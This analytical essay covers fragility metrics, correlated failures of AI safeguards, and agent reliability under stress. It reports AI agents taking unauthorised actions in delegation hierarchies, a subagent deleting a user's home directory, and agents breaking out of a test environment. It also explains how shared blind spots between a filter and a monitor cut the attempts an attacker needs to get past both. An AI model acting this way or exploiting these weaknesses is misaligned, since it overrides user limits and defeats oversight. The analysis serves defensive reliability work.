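Higher public debt is worse, so a positive H means fragility. Taleb and colleagues assumed that growth in seven countries was 2 percentage points a year lower than forecast, and then varied it. H was positive for every country, and ranged from 0.3 to 2.1 percent of GDP at one mean deviation. Debt rose by 26.2 percent of GDP in Country A and 23.7 percent in Country G in the central scenario, so the two look similar in an ordinary stress test. But at two mean deviations, Country A had the lowest H of the seven, at 1.1 percent of GDP, and Country G had the highest, at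 8.5 percent. The real curvature may be greater, because interest rates in the model don't rise when growth falls.

All these numbers describe the models, and Taleb and colleagues don't check whether banks with a worse H later got into more trouble. Taleb and Douady claim that the test outperforms ordinary stress tests. They cite cases such as Dexia, a bank that got into distress days after passing an ordinary stress test, but give no systematic comparison.

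### Where the sign misleads

Suppose a system's probability of failure follows a logistic curve centred at stress 5:

f(s) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(s − 5)])

With Δ = 1, the three-point test gives the following results.

| Stress | Probability of failure | H |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | +0.01 |
| 3 | 12% | +0.04 |
| 5 | 50% | 0 |
| 7 | 88% | −0.04 |
| 9 | 98% | −0.01 |

The test classifies the system as fragile at stress 3, where it usually works, and as robust at stress 5, where it fails half the time. It classifies the system as benefiting from variability at stress 7, where it usually fails, and at stress 9, where it is almost certain to fail. Ranking systems by H alone would therefore favor those that are nearly certain to fail.

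A sudden threshold causes the opposite problem. If a cup takes no damage below stress 10 and shatters above it, a test at 5 with Δ = 1 gives H = 0, the same as for an unbreakable cup. A test at 8 also gives H = 0 with Δ = 1, but it gives H = +0.5 with Δ = 3.

The sign of H can also depend on the unit of stress. On the logistic curve through Claude Opus 4.5's two time horizons, the model fails on 28.5% of 1-hour tasks. If we measure stress in minutes, we can vary it equally in both directions by using equal numbers of 30-minute and 90-minute tasks. The model fails on 27.3% of these, so H is negative. If we measure stress by the logarithm of task length, we halve and double the length instead. With equal numbers of 30-minute and 2-hour tasks, the model fails on 29.2%, so H is positive. Both units are valid, so an evaluator has to choose the one that matches how task length varies in practice.

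Measuring H also takes many trials. At stress 3 on the curve above, a tester who runs 100 trials at each of the three levels gets a standard error of about 0.04, which is as large as H. Reducing the error to half of H takes about 1,300 trials in total. The banks in the working paper didn't have this problem because each scenario in a financial model gives a single exact answer.

### How well the replies work

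Taleb (2018), in *(Anti)Fragility and Convex Responses in Medicine*, accepts that an S-shaped response must curve upwards at first, because harm starts at zero, and must eventually level off, because harm has a ceiling and something already broken can't break much more. On this view, the negative H at stress 7 is correct. Alternating between 6 and 8 leads to failure 84% of the time, compared with 88% at a steady 7, because the calmer periods give the system some chance of avoiding failure. This is a good defence of H as a measure of the effect of variability, but it also means that H doesn't measure how easily the system fails.

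Another reply is that the test should use expected damage instead of the probability of failure. Taleb and Douady classify S-shaped payoffs as robust because the loss has a limit, and they are concerned with losses that keep growing. If the damage from a failure grows with the square of the stress, the expected damage at stress 7 has an H of about +0.5, and the system counts as fragile again. If the damage is only proportional to stress, H stays negative. The reply therefore works for some kinds of damage, and the evaluator has to know how damage grows with stress.

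The most practical reply is to report H next to the level of harm. Taleb and colleagues present H as an addition to the ordinary stress test. A result such as "88% failures, and slightly fewer if the stress varies" would not mislead readers. Taleb and Douady also define antifragility more strictly than by the sign of H. They require a limit on losses as well as a gain from variability, and say that no single number can capture both.

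To detect thresholds, Taleb and colleagues advise repeating the test with a larger Δ. This found the cup's breaking point at stress 10, but only because Δ happened to be large enough. They admit there is no obvious rule for when to stop increasing Δ, and say testers should never claim to know the full shape of the response.

Taleb also treats a sudden threshold as the limit of a smooth S-shaped curve. A thousand cups have slightly different breaking points, so a few break early and show that the threshold is near. If the breaking points have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, a test at 8 with Δ = 1 gives an H of +0.06, but a test at 5 still gives almost zero. This warning may be missing for AI, because a thousand copies of a model have the same parameters. Random word choice can smooth a threshold, but a backdoor may still give no early sign.

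### Antifragility as a goal for AI safety

The idea of gaining from variability is most clearly useful to doctors, because they control the dose. In *Working With Convex Responses*, Taleb and West (2022) apply the same three-point formula to cancer treatment and ask whether 120% of a dose followed by 80% works better than two equal doses. In *A concept of antifragility for dynamical systems*, Sontag (2024) compares pulses of extreme treatment with a steady average one. In both papers, antifragility describes the shape of a fixed response.

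Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, use the word differently, to mean a system that gets safer over time. They argue that a safety test before release is not enough because attackers adapt and conditions change. They think developers should keep exposing AI systems to controlled shocks and learning from them.

They start with a definition of a black swan, Taleb's term for a rare, severe and unexpected event. An agent chooses the policy (its rule for deciding what to do) that looks best according to its beliefs about the world. Let V(π) be the expected total reward of policy π in the real world, π* the policy that is really best, and πₜ the one the agent chooses at time t. The robustness gap is

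G(t) = V(π*) − V(πₜ)

A black swan occurs when G(t) is large. Jin and Lee don't say how large.

This definition doesn't match the usual meaning of fragility very well, because it covers false beliefs that lower the expected reward in general and can miss the rarest disasters. An agent that wastes half its time every day has a large gap, even though nothing rare or surprising happens. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million reduces the expected reward by only $1, so an agent that overlooks it has a tiny gap.

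Jin and Lee claim that black swans are inevitable in complex AI systems, using theorems adapted from *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024), which traces black swans to human misperception. Their central theorem is that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct false beliefs that make a disastrous policy look best. This shows that such beliefs are possible, but not that every agent has them.

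A further result gives a minimum size for the gap:

G ≥ c − (δ + ε)

Here c is how badly the agent misjudges the policy it chose, ε is how badly it misjudges the best policy, and δ is how much better the chosen policy looks. Suppose an agent values plan A at 100 and plan B at 95, but their true values are 20 and 95. Then c = 80, δ = 5 and ε = 0, and the gap is at least 75. The result is sound, but it assumes that the agent makes a serious misjudgement, when the question is whether such a misjudgement is inevitable.

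Jin and Lee also argue from experience. New kinds of attack, including tiny changes to images and hidden backdoors, have repeatedly surprised researchers, and users keep finding ways around the safeguards of language models. This is good evidence that more surprises will come, and probably a better argument than the theorems. Jin and Lee add that experts disagree about extreme risks, so some of them must be wrong. But this affects a deployed system only if its builders are among those who are wrong.

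Finally, Jin and Lee say that a once-in-a-decade disaster is almost guaranteed over a long enough period. At a constant 10% a year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is 96%. But if the annual probability starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance that the disaster ever happens is only about 19%. Whether it is inevitable depends on how fast the probability falls, and the programme they recommend is meant to lower it.

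### Measuring improvement over time

Jin and Lee call a system antifragile if its regret, the average gap so far, decreases over time, and fragile if its regret increases. They intend this definition to cover a whole community that updates its beliefs about threats, which Taleb and Douady's definition does not cover.

The average can hide a recent deterioration. If the gap is 10, 2, 2 and 4 in successive years, the running averages are 10, 6, 4.7 and 4.5. The system still counts as antifragile in the fourth year, although its gap has just doubled. Looking at the latest gaps separately would be safer.

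Falling regret also doesn't show that the shocks caused the improvement. A developer can reduce regret by fixing bugs without ever running a stress test. To find out whether stress helps, developers could train two copies of a model, expose only one to controlled shocks, and compare how both handle new shocks.

Nobody knows the best policy in the real world, so nobody can calculate the true gap. Jin and Lee allow a comparison with the best model of the world that people can build, but this leaves out dangers nobody has thought of. They acknowledge that antifragility is tricky to measure and that reliably shrinking the gap is an open problem.

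### Multi-agent systems under stress

*When Stress Becomes Signal*, a May 2026 study from Santander AI Lab (de la Chica, Vera and Rodríguez, 2026), looked for signs of antifragility in groups of language-model agents assessing the risks facing a bank. The researchers wrote 50 clean prompts and made ten harder versions of each by adding contradictions, excess detail, ambiguous references and outdated information in varying amounts. They gave all 550 prompts to five arrangements of agents, and an automatic judge scored each answer on four scales from 0 to 1.

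| Arrangement | Quality, clean | Quality, stressed | Relative drop | "Jensen gap" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 0.83 | 0.57 | 32% | 0.079 |
| Specialists and a coordinator | 0.81 | 0.55 | 33% | 0.087 |
| Optimist, pessimist and arbitrator | 0.83 | 0.55 | 34% | 0.078 |
| The same debate with a controller | 0.82 | 0.55 | 33% | 0.081 |
| Three analysts and a consensus builder | 0.84 | 0.54 | 35% | 0.098 |

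All five arrangements performed about a third worse under stress, and adding agents didn't help. The study still classifies them all as "antifragility-compatible" because their Jensen gaps are positive.

To measure this gap, the researchers first fitted curves that predict the judge's scores from the amount of each kind of stress. They then worked backwards from each answer's scores to the stress that would best explain them. The spread of these reconstructed stresses was 42% to 52% larger than the spread of the real ones. This gap is a different measure from the H of the three-point test. The researchers interpret it as a sign that the agents' responses contain a pattern from which a future system could learn.

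There is a simpler explanation for at least part of the gaps. On average, the fitted curves explain slightly less than half of the variation in the scores. The rest may come from differences between prompts or from chance, and inferring stress from the scores can turn it into apparent differences in stress. Similarly, a thermometer with random errors gives readings that vary more than the temperature does. The confidence intervals for the gaps lie well above zero, but they don't rule this out, because resampling the data keeps the same errors. Running the method on artificial scores with a known amount of noise would show how much of the gaps is real.

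The intervals also overlap, so the data don't clearly establish which arrangement has the largest gap. Detecting curvature takes at least three points, and the clean and stressed averages provide only two. The researchers could test for fragility in Taleb's sense more directly by checking whether quality falls faster at higher levels of stress.

De la Chica and colleagues report that none of the systems improved under stress. They acknowledge that they covered only one subject, relied on an automatic judge and didn't let the systems learn from their mistakes. Their solid finding is the drop in quality, which is ordinary evidence that the systems lack robustness.

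### Failures that leave nothing to learn from

Taleb and West's definition of antifragility addresses the obvious objection that nobody learns from a failure they don't survive. Because "to do well one must first survive", they require a system to have a limit on its worst losses before it can count as antifragile overall.

However, survival can mean the survival of a species or of its individual members. Natural selection, one of Taleb and Douady's examples of antifragility, strengthens a species by killing its weaker members. A species can't bring back its dead, but an AI developer can restore a model from a backup after any failure. The developer still can't make stolen data secret again or undo an attack on a hospital, so the objection matters most for damage outside its control.

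Jin and Lee reply that developers should cause only recoverable failures, do so in simulations or isolated test environments, release new versions to a few users first, and keep conventional safeguards in place. Whether this is enough depends on how dangerous the tests are. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe during deployment. Each stress test reduces that chance by a fifth, but also has its own chance of causing the catastrophe. The table shows the probability of avoiding it altogether.

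| Number of tests | Each test has a 1% risk | Each test has a 0.01% risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 92.1% | 95.9% |
| 10 | 89.5% | 98.8% |

With the riskier tests, four are better than none, but ten are worse than none. With well-isolated tests, the developer gains by continuing.

The case for learning from stress is thus strong if the test environment contains the system. Developers can't assume it will, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a test at the time. The most dangerous behaviours, such as breaking out, are also the most likely to defeat the isolation. Developers can test these behaviours with weaker models or fewer permissions, but they then have to assume that the results apply to the stronger system.

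## Systems with several components, copies and safeguards

A developer who worries that an agent might break out of its test environment usually adds safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous messages and a monitor that watches the agent's actions. The system then fails only if several parts fail together. How often that happens depends on how fragile each part is, and even more on whether the parts tend to fail at the same time.

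### Series, parallel and fault trees

Components are in **series** if the system needs all of them, and in **parallel** if it needs only one. If each of n components fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, then

series: P(system fails) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

parallel: P(system fails) = pⁿ

With p = 1%, ten components in series fail 9.6% of the time, while two in parallel fail once in 10,000.

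Ansar and colleagues propose that a linked system without redundancy breaks at the same stress as its weakest component. This is right if every component has an exact breaking point, but if breaking points are partly random, the system is more fragile than its weakest component. In the series example, no component fails more than 1% of the time, yet the system fails almost 10% of the time.

Engineers use a **fault tree** for systems in which some parts have backups and others do not. They write the failure at the top and work down to the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough. If the events are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities at an AND gate. At an OR gate, they can add the probabilities if they are small.

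Suppose an agent tries to send a confidential file to a stranger in one task in 1,000, and the file gets out only if a filter and a monitor both miss the attempt. Each misses about 1 attempt in 100, either because it misjudges the message (0.9%) or because its server is down (0.1%). Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both miss the same attempt, so the file gets out about once in 10 million tasks.

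But if the filter and the monitor run on the same server, one outage disables both. "Server down" is then a single event that appears in both branches of the tree, and both safeguards miss an attempt with probability

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009² = 0.00108

This is about 1 in 900, so the file gets out 11 times as often as the first calculation suggested. The fault tree gives the right answer only if the analyst knows that the server is shared.

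### Common-cause failures and the beta factor

Engineers call it a **common-cause failure** when several components fail together for one reason. The reason may be a flood, a batch of faulty parts, or a technician who makes the same mistake on both machines. Nobody can list every such cause, so nuclear engineers often use the **beta-factor model**, which replaces the list with a single number. β is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause that also disables the other component. If each of two components fails with probability Q, then

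P(both fail) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The table shows the result for two safeguards that each fail once in 100 demands.

| β | Probability that both fail |
| --- | --- |
| 0% (independent) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 900 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

At β = 10%, more than nine tenths of the joint failures have a shared cause. Adding a third safeguard of the same kind would only reduce the rate of joint failure from 1 in 925 demands to 1 in 1,000, because in this model a shared cause disables every safeguard. In more detailed versions, a shared cause may leave some safeguards working. If only half of the shared causes disable all three, all three fail about once in 2,000 demands.

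Engineers estimate β from records of past failures. Suppose that in records from pairs of pumps, one pump failed alone 90 times and both failed together 5 times. That makes 100 pump failures, of which 10 had a shared cause, so β is estimated at 10%. But with only five joint failures, the estimate depends heavily on chance, and β could be anywhere from 3.5% to 21%. Two safeguards with β in that range would fail together between once in 2,300 demands and once in 470.

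A single nuclear plant has too few joint failures to estimate β, so engineers pool records from many plants and judge which of the recorded causes could occur at their own. Where records are missing, they can use a checklist like the one in the standard IEC 61508, which awards points for measures such as physical separation and different designs, and converts the points into a value of β. Aviation engineers rely less on a single number. They search for shared causes one at a time, such as debris from a burst engine cutting several hydraulic lines, and then show that the design prevents each one or that it is unlikely enough to accept.

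Two safeguards can also fail together without sharing any part, because the same demand is hard for both. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss 0.5% of ordinary attacks, but 50.5% of the subtle attacks that make up 1% of the total. Each still misses 1% overall. Even if chance decides separately whether each one misses a given attack, the probability that both miss is

0.99 × 0.005² + 0.01 × 0.505² = 0.0026

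or about 1 in 390, as if β were 25%. In general, the probability that two equally good safeguards both fail is Q² plus the variance of the failure probability from one demand to the next. Safeguards that find every attack equally hard would come close to independence, but real attacks differ a lot in difficulty.

### Two copies of one model

Copies of a language model have the same parameters, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured this effect with 18,000 retail and finance tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. The first agent, always Mistral's mistral-small-24b, did its part of the task and passed the work to a second agent. A fixed program, not a model, decided whether each agent had broken a rule. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

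| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, measured | First agent's failures that the second avoids |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 8.0% |
| Smaller Mistral model | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 2.8% |
| Google's gemma-3-12b | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 12.7% |

When at least one of the two copies failed, both failed 90% of the time. Bhardwaj and colleagues advise developers to choose different models for redundancy, and found no consistent benefit from also choosing a different company. Using a different model significantly weakened the link between failures, but joint failures only fell from 36.3% to 33.1% in this experiment. A checker also needs to be competent. The smaller model was the worst choice to pair with the larger one, because it failed on almost everything the larger one failed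 on and on much else.

In a handoff, the second agent may fail just because it received bad work, so Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran a test in which the agents never saw each other's output. Two copies still failed together on 83% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. When a different model replaced one copy, the figure was 62% to 64%, so bad handoffs can't explain the whole effect.

Shared failures help when a task needs both agents to succeed. Because the two copies tended to fail on the same tasks, they both succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, whereas two independent agents with the same failure rates would both have succeeded on 38.1%. Multiplying probabilities therefore underestimates the reliability of a chain of such agents and overestimates the reliability of a backup.

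The error from assuming independence can be much larger when failures are rare. In a smaller test, the first agent, xAI's Grok 4.5, failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks, and the second agent failed on 113. If these failures were independent, both agents would be expected to fail on the same task about 2 times. Instead, the second agent failed on all 33 tasks that Grok failed, which is 17 times the expected number, compared with 2.5 times for the two copies. The handoff may explain part of this result. If two safeguards each fail once in a million demands, assuming independence could understate their joint failures by a factor of up to a million.

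These experiments covered only two kinds of work, mostly with mid-sized models. Bhardwaj and colleagues say nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong for the most capable models.

### What can be claimed without independence

A developer who does not know how failures are related can claim only that two safeguards fail together no more often than the more reliable one fails. If each fails once in 100 demands, she can claim only that both fail together at most once in 100 demands, the same rate as for one safeguard. For a chain of four agents that each succeed on 75% of tasks, the guaranteed success rate is zero, because each agent could fail on a different quarter of the tasks.

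Data on joint behaviour gives a better guarantee. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran four copies of a model on 717 tasks and measured how often each copy, and each pair, succeeded. They then computed the worst pattern of failures consistent with those measurements. This guaranteed, with 95% confidence, that all four copies would succeed on at least 24.6% of tasks. Adding the success rates of each group of three raised the guarantee to 41.2%. All four copies actually succeeded on 53.3% of tasks.

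A standard statistical model of dependence can overestimate how often components all succeed together, even when it matches their individual and pairwise success rates exactly. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three components for which such a model implies a joint success rate of 39.2%, but the true rate was 33.0%. The fitted model's "95% confident" lower bound was correct in 36% of simulations with 250 tasks and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the uncertainty around the wrong value.

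The beta-factor model has the same weakness with three or more safeguards. If each of three safeguards fails once in 100 demands and each pair fails together once in 1,000, all three might fail together as often as once in 1,000 demands, or never. Testers can find out how often this happens only by running all three on the same demands.

### Failures that arrive together

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a model, each copy does one task a day, and each task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure. The company can expect an average of one failure a day, but the pattern of failures depends on what triggers them.

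| Cause of the failures | Days with any failure | Average failures on such a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance, separately for each copy | 63% | 1.6 |
| A trigger that reaches 100 copies at once | 1% | 100 |
| A trigger that reaches every copy at once | 0.01% | 10,000 |

A trigger could be a new file format or a change to a web page that every copy reads. If a trigger reached every copy, the company would wait an average of 27 years for the first failure and then have 10,000 in one day. A support team that can repair two failures a day could not keep up. Updating the copies in stages, or using several different models, limits how many can fail at once.

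A failure can also cause further failures. Pan and colleagues describe a simulation of a self-driving car's perception software in which an error in one module raised the error rate of others. Statistical models that treated the modules as independent fitted the results less well. If each failure triggers r others on average, one initial failure leads to an average total of 1/(1 − r) failures, including the first. The total is 2 for r = 0.5 and 10 for r = 0.9, and if r reaches 1 the failures may spread through the whole system. No field records yet exist for estimating r for AI agents, because such records would have to include every handoff between agents.

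### Longer chains of delegation

In July 2026, a user asked an OpenAI coding agent to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite this case in *MasDrift* and test whether ordinary delegation makes such failures more likely. They wrote 600 office tasks in which the user asks for preparatory work but withholds permission for certain actions. For example, an agent might be asked to draft a referral letter and have a tool for faxing it, but no permission to send it. Nobody attacks or misleads the agents. The table gives averages over five models.

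| Arrangement | Agents doing the work | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 1 | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Network of equals | 8 | 0.6% | 85.7% |
| One level of supervision | 2 | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Two levels | 4 | 11.7% | 98.1% |
| Three levels | 8 | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Adding a third level of supervision raised the share of completed tasks by half a percentage point and the share of tasks with unauthorised actions by 8 points. The number of agents doesn't explain the increase in unauthorised actions, since eight agents of equal rank violated the user's limits hardly more often than one agent. But deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these from the effect of depth.

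They argue that the user's restrictions get lost when one agent restates the task for the next, usually at the first handoff. This fits the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In hierarchies made up entirely of Sol, the agents lost or weakened the restriction in 46.5% of tasks but took an unauthorised action in only 1.0%. When Sol led a team of the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate of unauthorised actions rose to 24.9%, compared with 9.4% for teams made up entirely of Nano. The mixed team was more fragile than a team of either model, which testing the models separately would not have shown.

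The explanation doesn't work as well for the other four models. With three levels, they took unauthorised actions in 24.5% of tasks on average, but an AI judge found that the restriction had been lost or weakened in only 3.6%. The judge caught 83% of such losses in a sample that people had checked, so it probably didn't miss many. In most of the violations, the restriction must have reached the agent, which went ahead anyway. A developer who improved only the handoffs would therefore prevent few of the violations.

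Pan and colleagues caution that most studies of this kind are preprints that use simulated tasks, so the percentages are not estimates of how often real deployments fail.

### Safeguards as components

A safety method is itself a component that can fail. What matters is how it performs on the failures it is supposed to catch:

P(failure gets through) = P(agent fails) × P(safeguard misses it | agent fails)

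A checker that misses 1% of randomly chosen errors may still miss most of the errors that a particular agent makes. This is likely if the checker and the agent have something in common.

| Safeguard | What it may share with the agent |
| --- | --- |
| A copy of the same model as checker | All its parameters, and so its blind spots |
| A filter trained on known attacks | The list of attacks used to train the agent |
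| A monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning | The reasoning, which may not reveal what the agent will do |
| Permissions that agents pass to each other | The handoffs in which restrictions get lost |

Xu and colleagues compared two ways of enforcing permissions. In the first, each agent passed a list of permissions to the next and could narrow it but not widen it. This stopped every unauthorised action, but the agents narrowed the list so much that it blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary actions, and the share of completed tasks fell by up to 36.3 percentage points. In the second, a separate agent wrote rules from the user's original request, and the system checked every action against them. This reduced unauthorised actions for every model and changed the completion rate by at most 4.5 points. The second method works better because a garbled handoff between agents can't alter the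 rules. It still relies on a language model to understand the request, so an ambiguous one could mislead both the agent that writes the rules and the agents it supervises.

Developers can test whether two safeguards share blind spots with relatively few attacks. Suppose a filter misses 100 of 10,000 test attacks. The tester then runs those 100 against the monitor, which normally misses 1 in 100. If the safeguards are independent, the monitor should miss about one. If it misses 11, then β, the fraction of failures with a shared cause, is about 10%. Showing directly that fewer than 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both safeguards would take 30,000 attacks without a joint miss.

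The overlap also helps an attacker. At β = 10%, he needs about 2,800 attempts for a 95% chance of getting past both safeguards, compared with about 30,000 if the safeguards were independent.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) had already proposed that developers assess combinations of safeguards explicitly. A developer would first argue that no single subsystem, such as an agent with its monitor, is likely to cause a catastrophe, and then that interactions between subsystems are unlikely to cause one. They warned of inputs too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to occur in use. They also argued that developers who rely on safeguards to contain a model should assume it will pursue its best available strategy for causing harm. This assumption is stricter than any value of β, because such a model would look for actions that every safeguard misses.

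Clymer and colleagues expected that developers of very advanced AI would eventually ask trusted AI advisors whether other systems are safe. The later results on copies of one model are a reason for caution, because an advisor built from the same model as the system it assesses may overlook the same dangers, and several such advisors could agree and all be wrong.

### Accidents that nobody listed

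A fault tree covers only the combinations of events that somebody thought of. Ten components form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems are therefore bound to have accidents that their operators can't foresee or understand. He meant systems that are both complex, so that parts affect each other in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

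*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises Perrow's view that there is no easy solution, because central control makes a system less complex but couples its parts more tightly, and decentralisation does the reverse. Adding instruments and safeguards can also backfire. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which further confused the operators.

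Researchers on high-reliability organisations reply that some organisations run hazardous systems for long periods without a major accident. They attribute this to redundancy, constant training, and staff who watch for small problems. These organisations also avoid Perrow's dilemma by letting the people closest to a problem decide, while everyone shares the same priorities.

The two sides disagree partly about time. Williams and Yampolskiy report an argument by Shrivastava and colleagues that an inevitable accident matters little in practice if it is far enough away. A plant that averages one accident in 10,000 years has a 0.4% chance of an accident in 40 years of operation. But a good record makes people complacent. Daily practice slowly departs from the written procedures, and when an emergency suddenly requires close coordination, the staff are no longer prepared for it. An organisation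 can therefore be highly reliable for years and then have the kind of accident Perrow described.

Perrow's claim is hard to test because it sets no time limit. The evidence for the reply is also weaker than it looks, since researchers chose these organisations for their good records, and some may just have been lucky. AI developers can copy the training and the reporting of small problems, but not the decades of experience with equipment that barely changes, because they replace their models within months.

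### Robust to what the designer expects

In 1999, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle argued that designers who optimise a system against the disturbances they expect make it fragile to unexpected ones. They called the result "highly optimized tolerance". One of their examples is a forest divided by firebreaks.

In a simplified example, a forester looks after a northern and a southern forest of 1,000 hectares each. She can divide them into at most 20 plots in total, and a fire burns the whole plot it starts in. So far, 99% of fires have started in the north.

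| Average area burned per fire | 10 plots in each forest | 18 plots north, 2 south |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% of fires start in the north | 100 hectares | 60 hectares |
| Half of fires start in the north | 100 hectares | 278 hectares |

The optimised design loses 40% less forest than the even design while the pattern continues, but almost three times as much once the pattern changes. This trade-off arises because the forester has a fixed number of plots. With more firebreaks she could protect both forests better, so an improvement doesn't always create a weakness somewhere else.

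AI developers face a similar choice when they decide which attacks to train a model or a filter against. If they spend all their effort on known attacks, the system will look best when tested on them. They can check for this by testing the system on kinds of attack they left out of training. Perrow's account suggests simplifying the system and slowing it down, whereas Carlson and Doyle's suggests keeping some protection against disturbances that seem unlikely.

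### Scoring AI systems on coupling and complexity

Williams and Yampolskiy try to score AI systems on Perrow's two properties, coupling and complexity. For each thing the AI controls, an assessor rates both properties from 1 to 5 and converts the pair of ratings into a low, medium or high risk of a system accident. She also estimates how quickly the AI's output takes effect, how visible its workings are, how often a person checks it, and how easily an operator can correct a mistake.

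They admit that the difference between simple and complex is "ultimately subjective", because a process that baffles a beginner may be simple to an experienced operator. Their example of estimating the maximum damage shows how widely assessors could differ. If an AI controls the cooling of a nuclear plant, one assessor might expect a lost day of production, because there is a backup. Another might expect the loss of the reactor core, and a third might expect harm to millions of people. The answers differ because each assessor assumes that a different number of safeguards fail together, which is what the assessors need to find out.

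A capable agent can also create connections that no assessor knew about. Williams and Yampolskiy wrote in 2021 that researchers rarely took precautions against escape because they didn't believe current AI could leave the simulations it was tested in. An assessor who shared that belief would have given a low coupling score to the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

Questions about timing are more useful because developers can measure the answers. Suppose an agent's mistake does harm after 10 minutes and a person checks its work once an hour. She has a 17% chance of checking in time. If the system holds every risky action for an hour before carrying it out, she always has a chance to stop it without checking more often. Developers can plant mistakes to measure how many she notices.

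## Deciding without a probability of failure

A regulator who has to decide whether a company may release an AI agent can't wait until somebody knows how likely a disaster is. One response is to limit fragility instead of forecasting failures. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can forecast when a serious failure will happen.
2. Testers can measure how easily a system fails.
3. A less fragile system does less harm, whenever the stress comes.
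4. Regulators and developers should therefore set limits on fragility, without waiting for a forecast.

American nuclear regulators reason in a similar way when they require a plant's capacity to be at least 1.67 times its design earthquake.

### Testing the premises

Few decisions depend on knowing the date of a serious failure, which nobody can forecast. An insurer can set a fair premium without knowing which house will burn down, because it knows roughly how many will. The argument for deciding without a probability therefore needs the failure rate to be impossible to estimate too. That is plausible for an agent that attacks other companies' computers, but false for wrong answers in customer service, which a company can count.

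Testers can measure fragility only to stress they can apply, which excludes attacks that nobody has invented yet. An agent may also behave better if it recognises the test. These limits are a problem for the argument, because new and rare failures are the hardest to forecast and often the hardest to test for.

A less fragile system does less harm if the probability of failure falls at every level of stress, demand stays the same, and each failure is no worse than before. These conditions do not always hold. Suppose a developer halves the share of confidential tasks in which an agent leaks data, from 2% to 1%. If customers feel reassured and give it three times as many confidential tasks, leaks rise by half. Or suppose a company moves its passwords from 50 separate stores into one. If thieves break into it a tenth as often as they broke into the 50 stores combined, but each theft exposes 50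 times as many passwords, the expected number of stolen passwords rises fivefold.

Even if all the premises hold, the conclusion doesn't follow without some account of costs, because money spent on making one system less fragile can't be spent on another.

### Why priorities need demand frequency

A fragile system that nobody stresses does no harm, so ranking systems by fragility can be a poor way to decide which to repair. In the following example, a company can halve the fragility of only one of two systems.

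| | Emergency shutdown | Customer chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of failure under stress | 40% | 2% |
| How often the stress occurs | once in 1,000 years | 10 times a year |
| Expected failures per year | 0.0004 | 0.2 |
| Failures per year prevented by the repair | 0.0002 | 0.1 |

The shutdown system is 20 times as fragile, but repairing the chat system prevents 500 times as many failures. If a failed shutdown does 1,000 times as much damage as a failed chat, though, repairing the shutdown system prevents twice as much damage as repairing the chat system. But if emergencies occur only once in 10,000 years, repairing the chat system prevents five times as much damage. The two repairs are equally good if emergencies occur once in 2,000 years, and the company may have no idea whether they are more or less frequent than that.

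This objection rules out any ranking by fragility alone, but some limits on fragility can still be justified, because a decision-maker often needs to know only whether the frequency is above a break-even point. Suppose an isolated network costs $10,000 a year and reduces the chance that an agent's attempted attack reaches the outside world from 10% to 1%. If a successful attack does $100 million of damage, the network prevents an expected $9 million of damage per attempt, so it is worth the money if agents attempt such an attack more than once every 900 years. After July 2026, few developers could argue that attempts are rarer than that.

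A limit on fragility is therefore easiest to defend when reducing fragility costs little compared with the damage a failure would cause. If the break-even frequency is close to the range of plausible frequencies, someone has to estimate how often the stress will occur.

### Info-gap robustness

**Info-gap decision theory**, developed by the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, is a general method for making decisions with a poor estimate and no probabilities. The analyst asks how wrong the estimate could be before a decision stops meeting its requirement. She starts with the estimate ũ and considers wider and wider ranges around it. If errors are proportional, the range for an error of α runs from (1 − α)ũ to (1 + α)ũ. The robustness of a decision is

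α̂ = the largest α for which the requirement holds everywhere in the range

If the requirement is that stress stays below a capacity C, the worst value in the range is (1 + α)ũ, so

α̂ = C/ũ − 1

The water tank from the discussion of earthquakes has an HCLPF capacity of 0.334 g. If the estimated strongest shaking is 0.20 g, the tank's robustness is 0.334/0.20 − 1, or 67%. The real shaking could be 0.30 g without exceeding the capacity, but not 0.40 g. A safety margin of 1.67 is thus equivalent to an info-gap robustness of 67%, and neither number measures how likely the estimate is to be wrong by that much.

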